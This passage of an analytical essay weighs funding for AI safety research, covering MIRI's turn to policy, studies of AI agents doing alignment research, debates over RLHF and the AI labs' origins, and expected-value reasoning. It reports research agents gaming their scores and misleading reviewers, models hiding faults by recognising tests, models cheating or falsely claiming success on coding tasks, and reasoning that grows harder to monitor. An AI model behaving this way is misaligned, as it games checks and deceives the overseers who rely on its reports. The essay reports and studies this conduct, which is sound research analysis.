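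MIRI thought political efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. It did not consider alignment research worthless, but thought the research needed more time than AI companies would leave, so a halt would make it more valuable. If governments would not agree to a halt yet, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. Soares and Yudkowsky went further than some of their colleagues and thought people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment.

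One member of MIRI dissented in a note to the same update, expecting research to remain MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term. The member thought technical evidence aimed at regulators and the companies' decision-makers would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum was harsher, predicting that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research.

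MIRI has kept to its decision. In its communications strategy, its stated objective is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI reports that its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near future. For 2026, MIRI (2025) planned to spend about $8 million, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research. Most of that research is on governance, and MIRI describes its remaining technical alignment research as "a small amount". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the governance team, proposes halting dangerous advances while preserving access to today's safe applications.

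Donors have supported the new strategy. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz donated $10 million, which together with other gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. The political climate has changed too. MIRI notes that the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees have called for a potential slowdown of the industry. This counts against the view that nobody would listen, though a series of rogue AI incidents may have persuaded more people than MIRI did. A slowdown is also much less than the enforced halt MIRI wants.

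MIRI's argument about time also assumes that research proceeds at roughly the speed of human researchers. If AI systems can do the research, decades of work might fit into months, and MIRI would lose its strongest reason for giving up on a technical solution. But the human research that donors fund today would then be a tiny part of the total.

### Research done by AI

Anthropic has published several tests of whether AI can do alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduced faults such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with very little human help. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026) announces another study. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the agents in that study outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one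 is available to supervise it.

A larger study followed in August. It appeared on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, has a more cautious title. Chen and colleagues chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and reward hacking, and set AI agents to reduce each of them in a small language model. The process worked like this:

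1. Four agents surveyed the published research on the problem.
2. Five more agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, each chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results.
3. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the code. It rejected any method that used test data or copied the answers of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result.
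5. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour a method closed on each of three to five tests. They combined these shares by multiplication (a geometric mean), so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. They also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

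For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and in almost all of the simulated conversations in which an auditing program tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers to propose methods. These researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and all had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

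Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted ideas without seeing how they performed, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods on each problem and learned from the results. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. With one round of feedback, researchers might have fixed some of these ideas. Luck also inflates the agents' figure, which is the best of many imperfect measurements. If 150 equally good methods each get a score with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the luckiest will look about 13 points better than it is. Luck on that scale could not reverse a gap of 65 points.

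The agents were still much cheaper, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the processors, and one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. The study shows that a large, cheap search beats a single informed guess, but not whether the agents would beat a good human team with the same tests, processors and time to experiment.

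Chen and colleagues also gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups still relied on human work, since the agents had read the literature and people had built the tests, so the result doesn't show that human research no longer helps. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on an approach that human researchers had published in 2023, and agents that skipped the literature review closed about 21% of the gap instead of 29%, although that comparison rests on single runs.

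In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This resembles how companies would need today's AI to help align its successor. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and brought the model to 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best set had only about 2,400 examples. But the audit covered only the ten known problems, and the early version had already received some safety training.

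### Faults that a system can hide

In all these experiments, researchers had already identified the fault and knew how to provoke it. A system that can hide its faults is harder to correct, because it can improve its training score either by losing a bad habit or by getting better at detecting tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which it does 95% of the time. Its testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of their tests. If a new training method raises the recognition rate to 99%, that figure will fall to 0.1%. The method will seem to have removed four fifths of the problem without changing how the model behaves in the real world. Using a new test at the end won't help if the model recognises it too.

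The small models in the main study were probably too weak to do this, so their improvement is easier to believe but less informative about stronger models. When working with larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model more aware of being tested. This precaution is sensible but works only as long as researchers can detect that awareness.

One of the best current ways to detect it is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering or acting. Chen and colleagues used this to look for cheating by the research agents, and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer, with some attempts falling into more than one category. The agents discussed this openly in their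 reasoning, and one described resubmission as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Nobody knows how many agents cheated without writing it down, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to escape detection.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. This need not mean that Astra conceals anything, since reasoning can also become harder to follow when it is shorter or less like ordinary language. Whatever the cause, a company that catches misconduct mainly by reading a model's reasoning will catch less of it. Segerie had recommended reading an AI's written plans as an alternative to interpretability. As that alternative becomes less reliable, the case for examining the network directly gets stronger, even if the tools for doing so are still poor.

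### Who checks the work?

Many people hope to align superintelligence by having each generation of AI research the safety of the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written for the British government's AI Security Institute, examines this plan. People would first confirm that one generation of agents is not secretly pursuing its own aims. Those agents would then help to assess a slightly more capable generation, which would help to assess the one after it, and people would hand over more of the work each time. The plan depends on every assessment being right. If each had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, ten in a row would all be right only about 60% of the time.

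Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the agents are not sabotaging the research. They worry about honest errors on questions where human judgement is unreliable. It is easy to check whether a program runs, but much harder to judge what good behaviour in a test implies about an AI that will have real power, or how much confidence a set of related studies should give. Suppose that ten papers each halve the odds that a new AI is dangerous. If the papers are independent and the odds start out even, the risk falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten share an assumption that still has a 10% chance of being false after the papers appear, and that they provide no evidence if it is false. The risk is then about 5%, fifty times as high, although no individual paper contains a mistake.

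Human researchers make errors of this kind too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until later experiments and a new theory corrected them. In alignment the correction may come too late, because a wrong assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' errors to be harder to spot than human ones. Training an AI on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. Copies of the same AI are likely to share blind spots.

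Some of Bowkis and colleagues' evidence comes from the companies' own reports. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases. These errors are easy to catch because the tasks have definite outcomes. The claim that errors will be worse and harder to detect in questions of judgement still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often human researchers get such questions wrong. A fair test would compare AI systems' research with what people could achieve before the next model comes out, which may not be much.

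One proposed solution is to train AI on problems whose answers people can check and hope that its good judgement carries over to problems whose answers they can't. But someone would need to be able to evaluate those other answers to know whether it had. Another proposal is to divide a hard question into parts that people can judge, for example by having two AIs debate it and asking a person to settle the point on which they disagree. Some of the parts will still require difficult judgements, and existing methods handle overlapping evidence poorly.

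The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues, say that their own results may not extend to research that is hard to check, and chose problems with ready-made tests partly for that reason. Automated research has begun to work on known faults that have good tests. Using it to decide whether to trust an AI much more capable than its examiners will remain a hope until somebody shows that the examiners can catch errors they could not have found unaided. Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to find out. Experiments could measure how well non-experts, with AI assistance, judge questions whose answers only experts know. One team could also hide errors in a collection of papers while another tried to find them.

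The value of human research today depends heavily on how this turns out. Suppose that people do 2,000 researcher-years of work before AI takes over and adds the equivalent of another 98,000. If the value of an extra year is inversely proportional to the total, a human year is worth only a fiftieth of what it would be worth without the AI's contribution. But if there is a 20% chance that the AI's work turns out to be unreliable and people know not to use it, the human year keeps its full value in that case, and on average it is still worth about 22% as much. (If companies trust the faulty work anyway, better human research may do no good.)

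This calculation treats human work and AI work as interchangeable, but some human work makes the AI's contribution more useful. If a person builds a trustworthy test for a newly discovered fault, the August study's figures suggest that agents could then try about 150 remedies for less than $1,000, plus the cost of processors. A person who finds a better way to check difficult research could make all of the agents' other work more valuable. Another human proposal for reducing sycophancy, however, is probably worth much less than one was in 2023.

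## Could the research make things worse?

Some critics think safety research has done more harm than just wasting money and researchers' time, by bringing powerful AI closer or by making people trust it too soon. If they are right, the research can increase the risk it is meant to reduce, and a larger donation does more damage.

### A safety method that helped to sell chatbots

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works like this:

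1. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B − A)), where A and B are the scores. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%.
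3. The language model writes many more answers and learns by trial and error to produce ones that get high scores.

Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, at first under Dario Amodei. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he saw it as a first step towards the harder problem of training AI on tasks whose results people struggle to judge. More ambitious methods, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human, also need an AI to learn from scarce and expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought this was impractical. He also argued that nobody could properly study how an AI misleads its raters until somebody had built one that learned from ratings.

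Christiano thought companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became profitable. He added that holding it back would only have hidden how capable the models were, making progress more abrupt when people found out.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months earlier, and it already had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Habryka saw little difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 except RLHF. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment, and he credited RLHF with at least half of that. Christiano answered that people were mostly reacting to a free, convenient chat window and to two years of progress they hadn't noticed. He thought OpenAI could have had about as much success by training the model to imitate good conversations.

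In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, insulted and threatened users, and Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that a chatbot needed RLHF to be a viable product. Another reader pointed out that Sydney kept repeating itself, which earlier models without RLHF did not do, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

Christiano eventually estimated that AGI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. To see whether this difference matters, suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10% and that each extra year of preparation would lower it by half a percentage point. In the optimistic case of the earlier illustration, $100 million of research lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. The same research would do more harm than good if it also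 brought AGI forward by more than about ten weeks. Christiano's range is well below that, and most of Habryka's is above it.

The calculation treats lost time only as a harm, but ChatGPT also drew the attention of the public and politicians to AI, and Christiano thought it might even have been good for that to happen earlier. His most damaging admission was that he had expected the more ambitious methods to start working on fairly small language models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others for a few years and worked on something else without losing much.

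Most people in the field did not share Habryka's worry. In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that they generally disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of advancing capabilities should not be done". They also wrongly predicted that their colleagues would see safety and capabilities work as incompatible. Yet about two thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development. AE Studio suggested that they thought capabilities were advancing too fast for their own work to make much difference.

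The result is weaker than it looks because almost any useful research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities. A person could reject the statement and still oppose a project likely to greatly speed up AI. Anyone who thought the whole field was harmful would also have been less likely to work in it.

### Warnings that attracted builders

Christiano thought there was a better case for criticizing safety-minded people who helped train language models at all. Some of them did this work at companies their own community had helped create.

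The rationalist blogger Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) that warnings about superintelligence had helped create an organization that increased the danger. Elon Musk had read the warnings and at first hoped that a colony on Mars would provide a refuge. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told him that the AI would follow people there. Musk then co-founded OpenAI, which hired leading researchers to advance AI and publish the results.

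Hoffman argued that if OpenAI's research was relevant to superintelligence, the company had started a race. DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work, but now it had a reason to hurry, and OpenAI's publications would help less careful groups catch up. If the research was not relevant, which he thought more likely, OpenAI was diverting money and talent from people working on the real problem. Open Philanthropy had just given OpenAI more than it had recently given MIRI and three other safety organisations combined. Hoffman said he wouldn't be surprised to change his mind, but nobody he had asked would defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion.

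His objection to openness followed an essay by Scott Alexander, *Should AI Be Open*, which the Future of Life Institute republished. Alexander thought that if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, sharing it widely made sense because it would keep anyone from gaining too much power through a monopoly. But he expected AI to improve quickly and be hard to control. OpenAI later stopped publishing the details of its best models, which addressed this objection but did not make the race less intense.

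Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, extends the charge to all three leading companies:

- **DeepMind.** Its first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to the Singularity Institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn was another important early investor.
- **OpenAI.** Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, and months later they were among OpenAI's founders. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to the company, and Karnofsky joined its board.
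- **Anthropic.** Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded it in 2021, citing ideas about alignment. It soon received $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor to effective altruism.

Landau-Taylor adds that the community supplied these companies with talented recruits for years. He says he asked two of its leaders in 2013, including the head of MIRI, why their warnings would not inspire people to build AI faster. He says both knew the argument and accepted that this might happen, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh this risk. According to MIRI's transcript of the strategy meeting that October, Karnofsky began by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt had often complained to one another about the institute's plans.

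The links are real, but Landau-Taylor's conclusion fits oddly with his own views. He sees no good reason to think superintelligence is coming soon, and he argues that American institutions are getting worse, so if it were coming, he would want it sooner. On those assumptions, speeding up AI did little harm and may have helped. He accuses the community of failing by its own standards. One LessWrong reader noted that Landau-Taylor had long belonged to the wider rationalist community.

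In an Effective Altruism Forum thread about *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one commenter agreed that safety leaders had made poor decisions, such as the bungled attempt to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, but still thought slower progress was worthwhile because it would give people more time to learn from smaller accidents. A machine-learning researcher who replied to Hoffman in 2017 said his colleagues had discussed superintelligence over lunch and saw no danger in the models of the day, but he expected researchers to be much more careful as the danger came closer. The record since then is mixed. OpenAI was careful enough to shelve a model in 2026, but it had failed to notice its agents attacking Hugging Face.

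This charge applies mainly to advocates and investors, and less to a donor who funds a better test for deception. The warning also draws far fewer people into building advanced AI than it once did, because by 2026 everybody with the money to build it knows how valuable it could be.

### What would have happened anyway?

Whether the community sped AI up depends on what would have happened without it. Much of the progress had other causes. University researchers built the neural network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012, and Google's engineers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Google also had the money to build very large models. But it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 and did not offer it widely to the public until after OpenAI released ChatGPT. So without OpenAI the technology would probably still have arrived, but perhaps with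 less of a rush to sell it.

It is even harder to say who would have led the AI companies. Founders who had never heard of AI risk might have started later and taken fewer precautions. The heads of AI companies have now called for a potential slowdown, and it seems unlikely that all of them would have done so if nobody had warned them about the risk. Whether a few years' delay would have been better than more careful leadership is a matter of judgement, and most people who know the companies well enough to judge have worked for them, funded them or campaigned against them.

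People also tend to give too much credit to whichever event they are studying. Christiano complained that one could tell a story like Habryka's about the founding of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's managers, the release of GPT-3 and many other events, until their combined effects far exceeded total investment. He later conceded that the effects need not simply add up, because some events increase investment and others reduce it. If a hundred independent events each move investment up or down by $10 billion, the total typically moves by about $100 billion, not $1 trillion. Habryka's $10 billion was therefore not absurd, but nobody could confirm it from the total.

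The arguments against RLHF and against founding the companies both depend entirely on such guesses. These arguments give donors a reason to avoid projects that would mainly make AI more useful or start another competitor, but they are a poor basis for saying that safety work as a whole has done harm.

### Fixing the faults that everyone can see

Wei Dai, who had questioned his own motives as a critic in 2012, published a more general argument in November 2025. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and are therefore unlikely to release an AI, or allow its release, until the problem is solved. Dai's examples include a chatbot that helps terrorists make biological weapons or says it wants humans to die out. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may go ahead before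 it is solved.

Suppose an AI has one legible fault and one illegible fault, and its developer won't release it until the legible one is fixed. If researchers fix that fault a year early, the AI comes out a year early, and people have a year less to find and solve the illegible one. Dai concluded that work on very legible problems has little value and may do harm, much like capabilities research. He thought making an illegible problem legible was almost as good as solving it, because decision-makers would then wait for a solution.

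Dai avoided giving examples of illegible problems in the original post, since most readers would dismiss a good one. His follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes the concern that AI systems may be bad at philosophy. If people rely on them for safety research or for decisions about the distant future, a philosophical mistake could be catastrophic. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will fall dangerously far behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. One commenter thought that most philosophical questions could wait until after people had built AGI, as long as they could still correct it. This works only if the people who control the corrections use that control well.

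The weakest assumption is that leaders will wait to release an AI until its known faults are fixed. Several commenters doubted this, and one pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If the developer would have released the AI with the fault anyway, fixing the fault simply makes the AI safer.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that releasing the AI a year early adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe from illegible faults, while releasing it with the legible fault unfixed adds 20. Early work on the legible fault then does more harm than good only if the chance that the developer would have waited for a fix is above about 91%. If the two dangers were equally large, the threshold would be 50%. So Dai's argument is strongest for faults that are embarrassing but not very dangerous, such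 as a chatbot's rude remarks, because companies reliably fix those before a release and little harm results if they don't.

OpenAI did wait when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, a problem any executive can understand, and a researcher who solves it will bring the model's release closer. Whether this is good depends on what else is wrong with the model, and on whether OpenAI would have held it back for as long as the problem lasted. Dai's argument therefore also depends on what would happen without the research, but it concerns decisions that companies have yet to make, so people can at least watch what they do.

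Other commenters were suspicious of any argument that making something better will make people behave worse. Dai replied that capabilities researchers could say the same, since a more powerful AI also does harm only if somebody releases it too early. Another objection was that legibility comes gradually. Work on a half-understood problem can help others see it, so it may delay a release instead of speeding it up.

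One reader worried less about false confidence than about solutions that make the hidden problems worse, and named RLHF as the main example. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* explains that the method rewards whatever makes a person press the "approve" button, even if that means deceiving them. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Christiano accepts that a model can look fine and still be bad, but he replies that researchers can train other models without RLHF for comparison, that RLHF produces realistic cases of an AI misleading its overseers, and that companies would otherwise have hidden the same faults with cruder fixes.

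Dai also applied his argument to MIRI, which he thinks focuses too much on a takeover by misaligned AI. He argued that if someone appeared to solve that problem, the public would see no reason left to hold AI back, even though many other dangers would remain.

### Almost friendly

Karnofsky's first objection in 2012 was to the goal of friendly AI research itself. He imagined that the Singularity Institute had designed an AGI to maximise a "Friendly" goal, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He estimated that switching it on would have a more than 90% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as one caused by an unfriendly AI.

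Karnofsky relied partly on a comment by Dai about cryptography. Dai had pointed out that after decades of practice, experts still publish proofs that a code is secure and then discover that the proof is wrong, or that it used the wrong definition of "secure". Karnofsky added that the programmers might describe their values correctly but be mistaken about what those values would lead to, or that the AI might have a false picture of the world. By the institute's own arguments, even a small error of this kind could be fatal, and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment first.

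Muehlhauser agreed that friendly AI was extremely hard, but said that not trying would make an unfriendly AI almost certain. If careful design lowers the chance of disaster from 99% to 90%, it is enormously valuable. This answers Karnofsky only if people will build such an AI anyway. If a theory of friendly AI makes people more confident, and so raises the chance that somebody switches one on from 50% to 60%, the overall risk rises from 49.5% to 54%, even though each machine is safer. Karnofsky thought that people could build tools instead, and that the institute increased the danger by encouraging them to build agents. His objection therefore also depends on what developers would otherwise have done, and companies have since built agents without waiting for such a theory.

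Some commenters on LessWrong raised the possibility that a near miss, an AI that is almost friendly, could be worse than an AI whose goals ignore people entirely. The indifferent AI would probably kill everyone, leaving a universe with no suffering and no happiness. The almost friendly AI would try to keep people alive, but an error in its goals might make their lives terrible. If an empty universe has a value of zero, this outcome has a negative value. Suppose that a friendly AI project has a 10% chance of success, and that a near miss would be ten times as bad as success would be good. A 1% chance of a near miss would then be enough to cancel the expected benefit.

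A defender of the institute answered that only a rather specific kind of error would cause this, and asked for evidence that aiming at friendliness made such an error more likely. He accepted that this was possible, and hoped a team that came to believe it would reconsider its plans. Another commenter thought the easiest way to build an evil AI was to try to build a friendly one and get a plus or minus sign wrong.

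This later happened on a small scale. In 2019, OpenAI researchers training a language model with human feedback reported that a bug had reversed the sign of the reward. They had told their raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only such text, in fluent English. The researchers noticed the mistake only after training had finished. The model could not have failed in this way without information about what people disliked.

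The near-miss argument depends less than the others on what companies would otherwise have done, because the danger comes from giving a machine a detailed picture of human values. Developers now do this routinely, with or without funding for friendly AI research, so ending the research would not remove the danger. The bug did no lasting damage because the model could only write text and its makers could correct it. Research on keeping AI correctable makes a near miss less dangerous, and it can proceed without a perfect description of human values.

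## Is it the best use of money and talent?

Someone who accepts that powerful AI is dangerous, and that research can lower the danger without doing much harm, still has to choose between that research and other causes. The same money could buy mosquito nets, and the same engineer could work on vaccines. Muehlhauser claimed in 2012 that reducing AI risk comes first, at least for people who care enough about humanity's survival. Some supporters of this claim rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, an argument that depends little on facts about AI. Others rely on estimates of what the research achieves, so their conclusion can change as the field grows.

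### Tiny chances of vast benefits

Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, estimated that the future could hold 10⁵² human lives of 100 years each if people settle other solar systems and learn to run human minds on computers. In a passage reproduced in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), he concludes that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would do a hundred billion times as much good as saving a billion lives.

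The figures in the passage multiply out to ten billion times more than that, but the conclusion is the same either way. Karnofsky had noticed the same insensitivity to the facts in the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). It bothered him that most arguments for focusing on existential risk would sound equally good whatever was true of the world, the proposed project or the people running it.

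Yudkowsky had already shown where such reasoning can lead. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are a way of writing huge numbers. 3^^3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3, which has one arrow fewer than the mugger's number, is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes.

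An agent that multiplies the probability of the threat by the number of victims should pay, even if the threat is almost certainly false. Under a standard formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes less probable only as its description gets longer, with each additional bit roughly halving the probability. If adding an arrow takes ten bits, the threat becomes about a thousand times less probable, while the number of victims grows by a factor too large to write out in ordinary digits.

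Yudkowsky thought that paying would be a mistake, but a rule that forbids it is surprisingly hard to find. Most people would prefer a 99% chance of saving a thousand lives to a certainty of saving one, and would prefer a slightly smaller chance of saving a million to that. If each step cuts the chance by 1% and multiplies the lives by a thousand, every step looks worth taking, but after 2,300 steps the chance of saving anyone is about one in ten billion. To refuse the final gamble, a person has to refuse one of the earlier steps or have circular preferences. Some people hold that the value of additional lives levels off, which solves the problem but implies that past some point another billion lives count for almost nothing.

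But a low probability alone doesn't make something a Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky wrote in 2010 that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. He objected to investing in a story with no serious empirical grounding, where he could not tell how low the probability was.

Asteroids are an example of a small risk with solid evidence behind it. An impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, so the chance of one in any century is around one in a million. If such an impact would kill all 8 billion people, and $100 million of telescopes and tracking removed the danger for a century, each expected life saved would cost $12,500. GiveWell's charities save lives for less, but funding the telescopes would not be a case of Pascal's mugging.

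Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, answered Karnofsky that donors do not need an exact probability. He could not say how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he was confident that the chance was at least one in a thousand, which is enough to bet on. Karnofsky replied that he could not comfortably put the Singularity Institute's chance of success above any threshold, except because he felt his brain could not assign such low probabilities. This seems too sceptical, since an organisation that had already persuaded intelligent people to study a real technology surely had a better chance of mattering than a stranger who claims magic powers.

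### How far to discount an uncertain estimate

Karnofsky made his objection more precise a year later in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), arguing against ranking charities by rough calculations, even if they are as likely to be too low as too high. One example was a choice between a restaurant with 3 reviews averaging 5 stars and another with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with such cases by adding ten imaginary reviews with the site's average score, then 3.66. That formula gives the first restaurant a rating of 3.97 and the second 4.70.

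To adjust an estimate of a charity's value in the same way, a donor needs a prior, meaning a view of how much good such actions usually do, formed before seeing the estimate. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the prior is centred on zero, then:

adjusted value = estimate × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

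The variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely values are spread. If an estimate of 1,000 has an error SD of 1,000 and the prior has an SD of 10, the adjusted value is 1,000 × 100 ÷ (100 + 1,000,000), or about 0.1. The table shows the results for other estimates and priors.

| Estimate (and the SD of its error) | Adjusted value if the prior SD is 10 | If it is 100 | If it is 1,000 |
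| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 99 |

In the column for a prior SD of 10, a more extravagant claim is worth less. Karnofsky thought people should treat the mugger's claims this way, since a threat to harm one person is more credible than a threat to harm a hundred. He also argued that people usually discount such claims far too little. Someone who allows a 99.99% chance that the mugger's argument is worthless still counts a ten-thousandth of the claimed value, and the mugger can offset that by making the claim ten thousand times larger.

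The formula also shows how a donor could trust a high estimate. With a prior SD of 10, the adjusted value of an estimate of 1,000 reaches 500 only if the error SD falls to 10. Reducing it that far would require averaging 10,000 independent estimates, each as rough as the original. In practice, donors look for different kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion, as Karnofsky recommended.

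Critics replied that the choice of prior determines the answer. In the row for an estimate of 1,000, the adjusted value ranges from 0.1 to 500, although the evidence is the same. With a prior SD of 10, a true value of 1,000 is a hundred standard deviations from the average and more than 10²¹⁷¹ times less likely than an average value. Someone who starts from that prior has practically assumed that outstanding opportunities do not exist, but people have found a few, such as the eradication of smallpox.

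The size of the adjustment also depends on the shape of the prior. Ord agreed in the comments that donors should adjust their estimates, but denied that a normal distribution suits cases like the mugging. A prior based on ratios reduces high estimates less. If charities typically differ from the average by a factor of ten, and an estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten, then an estimate of 1,000 times the average shrinks to about 32 times. With this prior, a higher estimate always gives a higher adjusted value if the typical error stays the same.

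The dispute also affected ordinary charities. Another commenter, David Barry, took an estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, saves a life for $100, and assumed that the figure came from the best 5% of programmes. The typical cost of saving a life would then be about $4,500 if most charities in the field fall within a 10,000-fold range of cost-effectiveness, or about $260 if they fall within a tenfold range. He thought GiveWell believed in something like the wider range and Giving What We Can, another group that recommended charities, in the narrower one.

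The same choice can determine whether AI research looks more cost-effective than mosquito nets. The most optimistic of the earlier estimates, $12.50 per expected life, makes the research about 300 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. If such estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 100, and the prior is centred on those charities with a typical spread of a factor of ten, the research is only about three times as cost-effective. But GiveWell chose its charities because they were unusually good. If the prior is instead centred on projects a tenth as good, the research is about half as cost-effective as the charities.

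Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than the formula, and said he would keep his objection even if somebody found a flaw in the mathematics. Amodei thought maximising expected value might be the right goal in principle, but that people who write down explicit probabilities and payoffs often do worse than people who rely on heuristics and intuition. The formula is a good reason to distrust a surprisingly high estimate, but people can't use it to work out how much to distrust the estimate unless they agree on what is normal.

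### One donor and the whole problem

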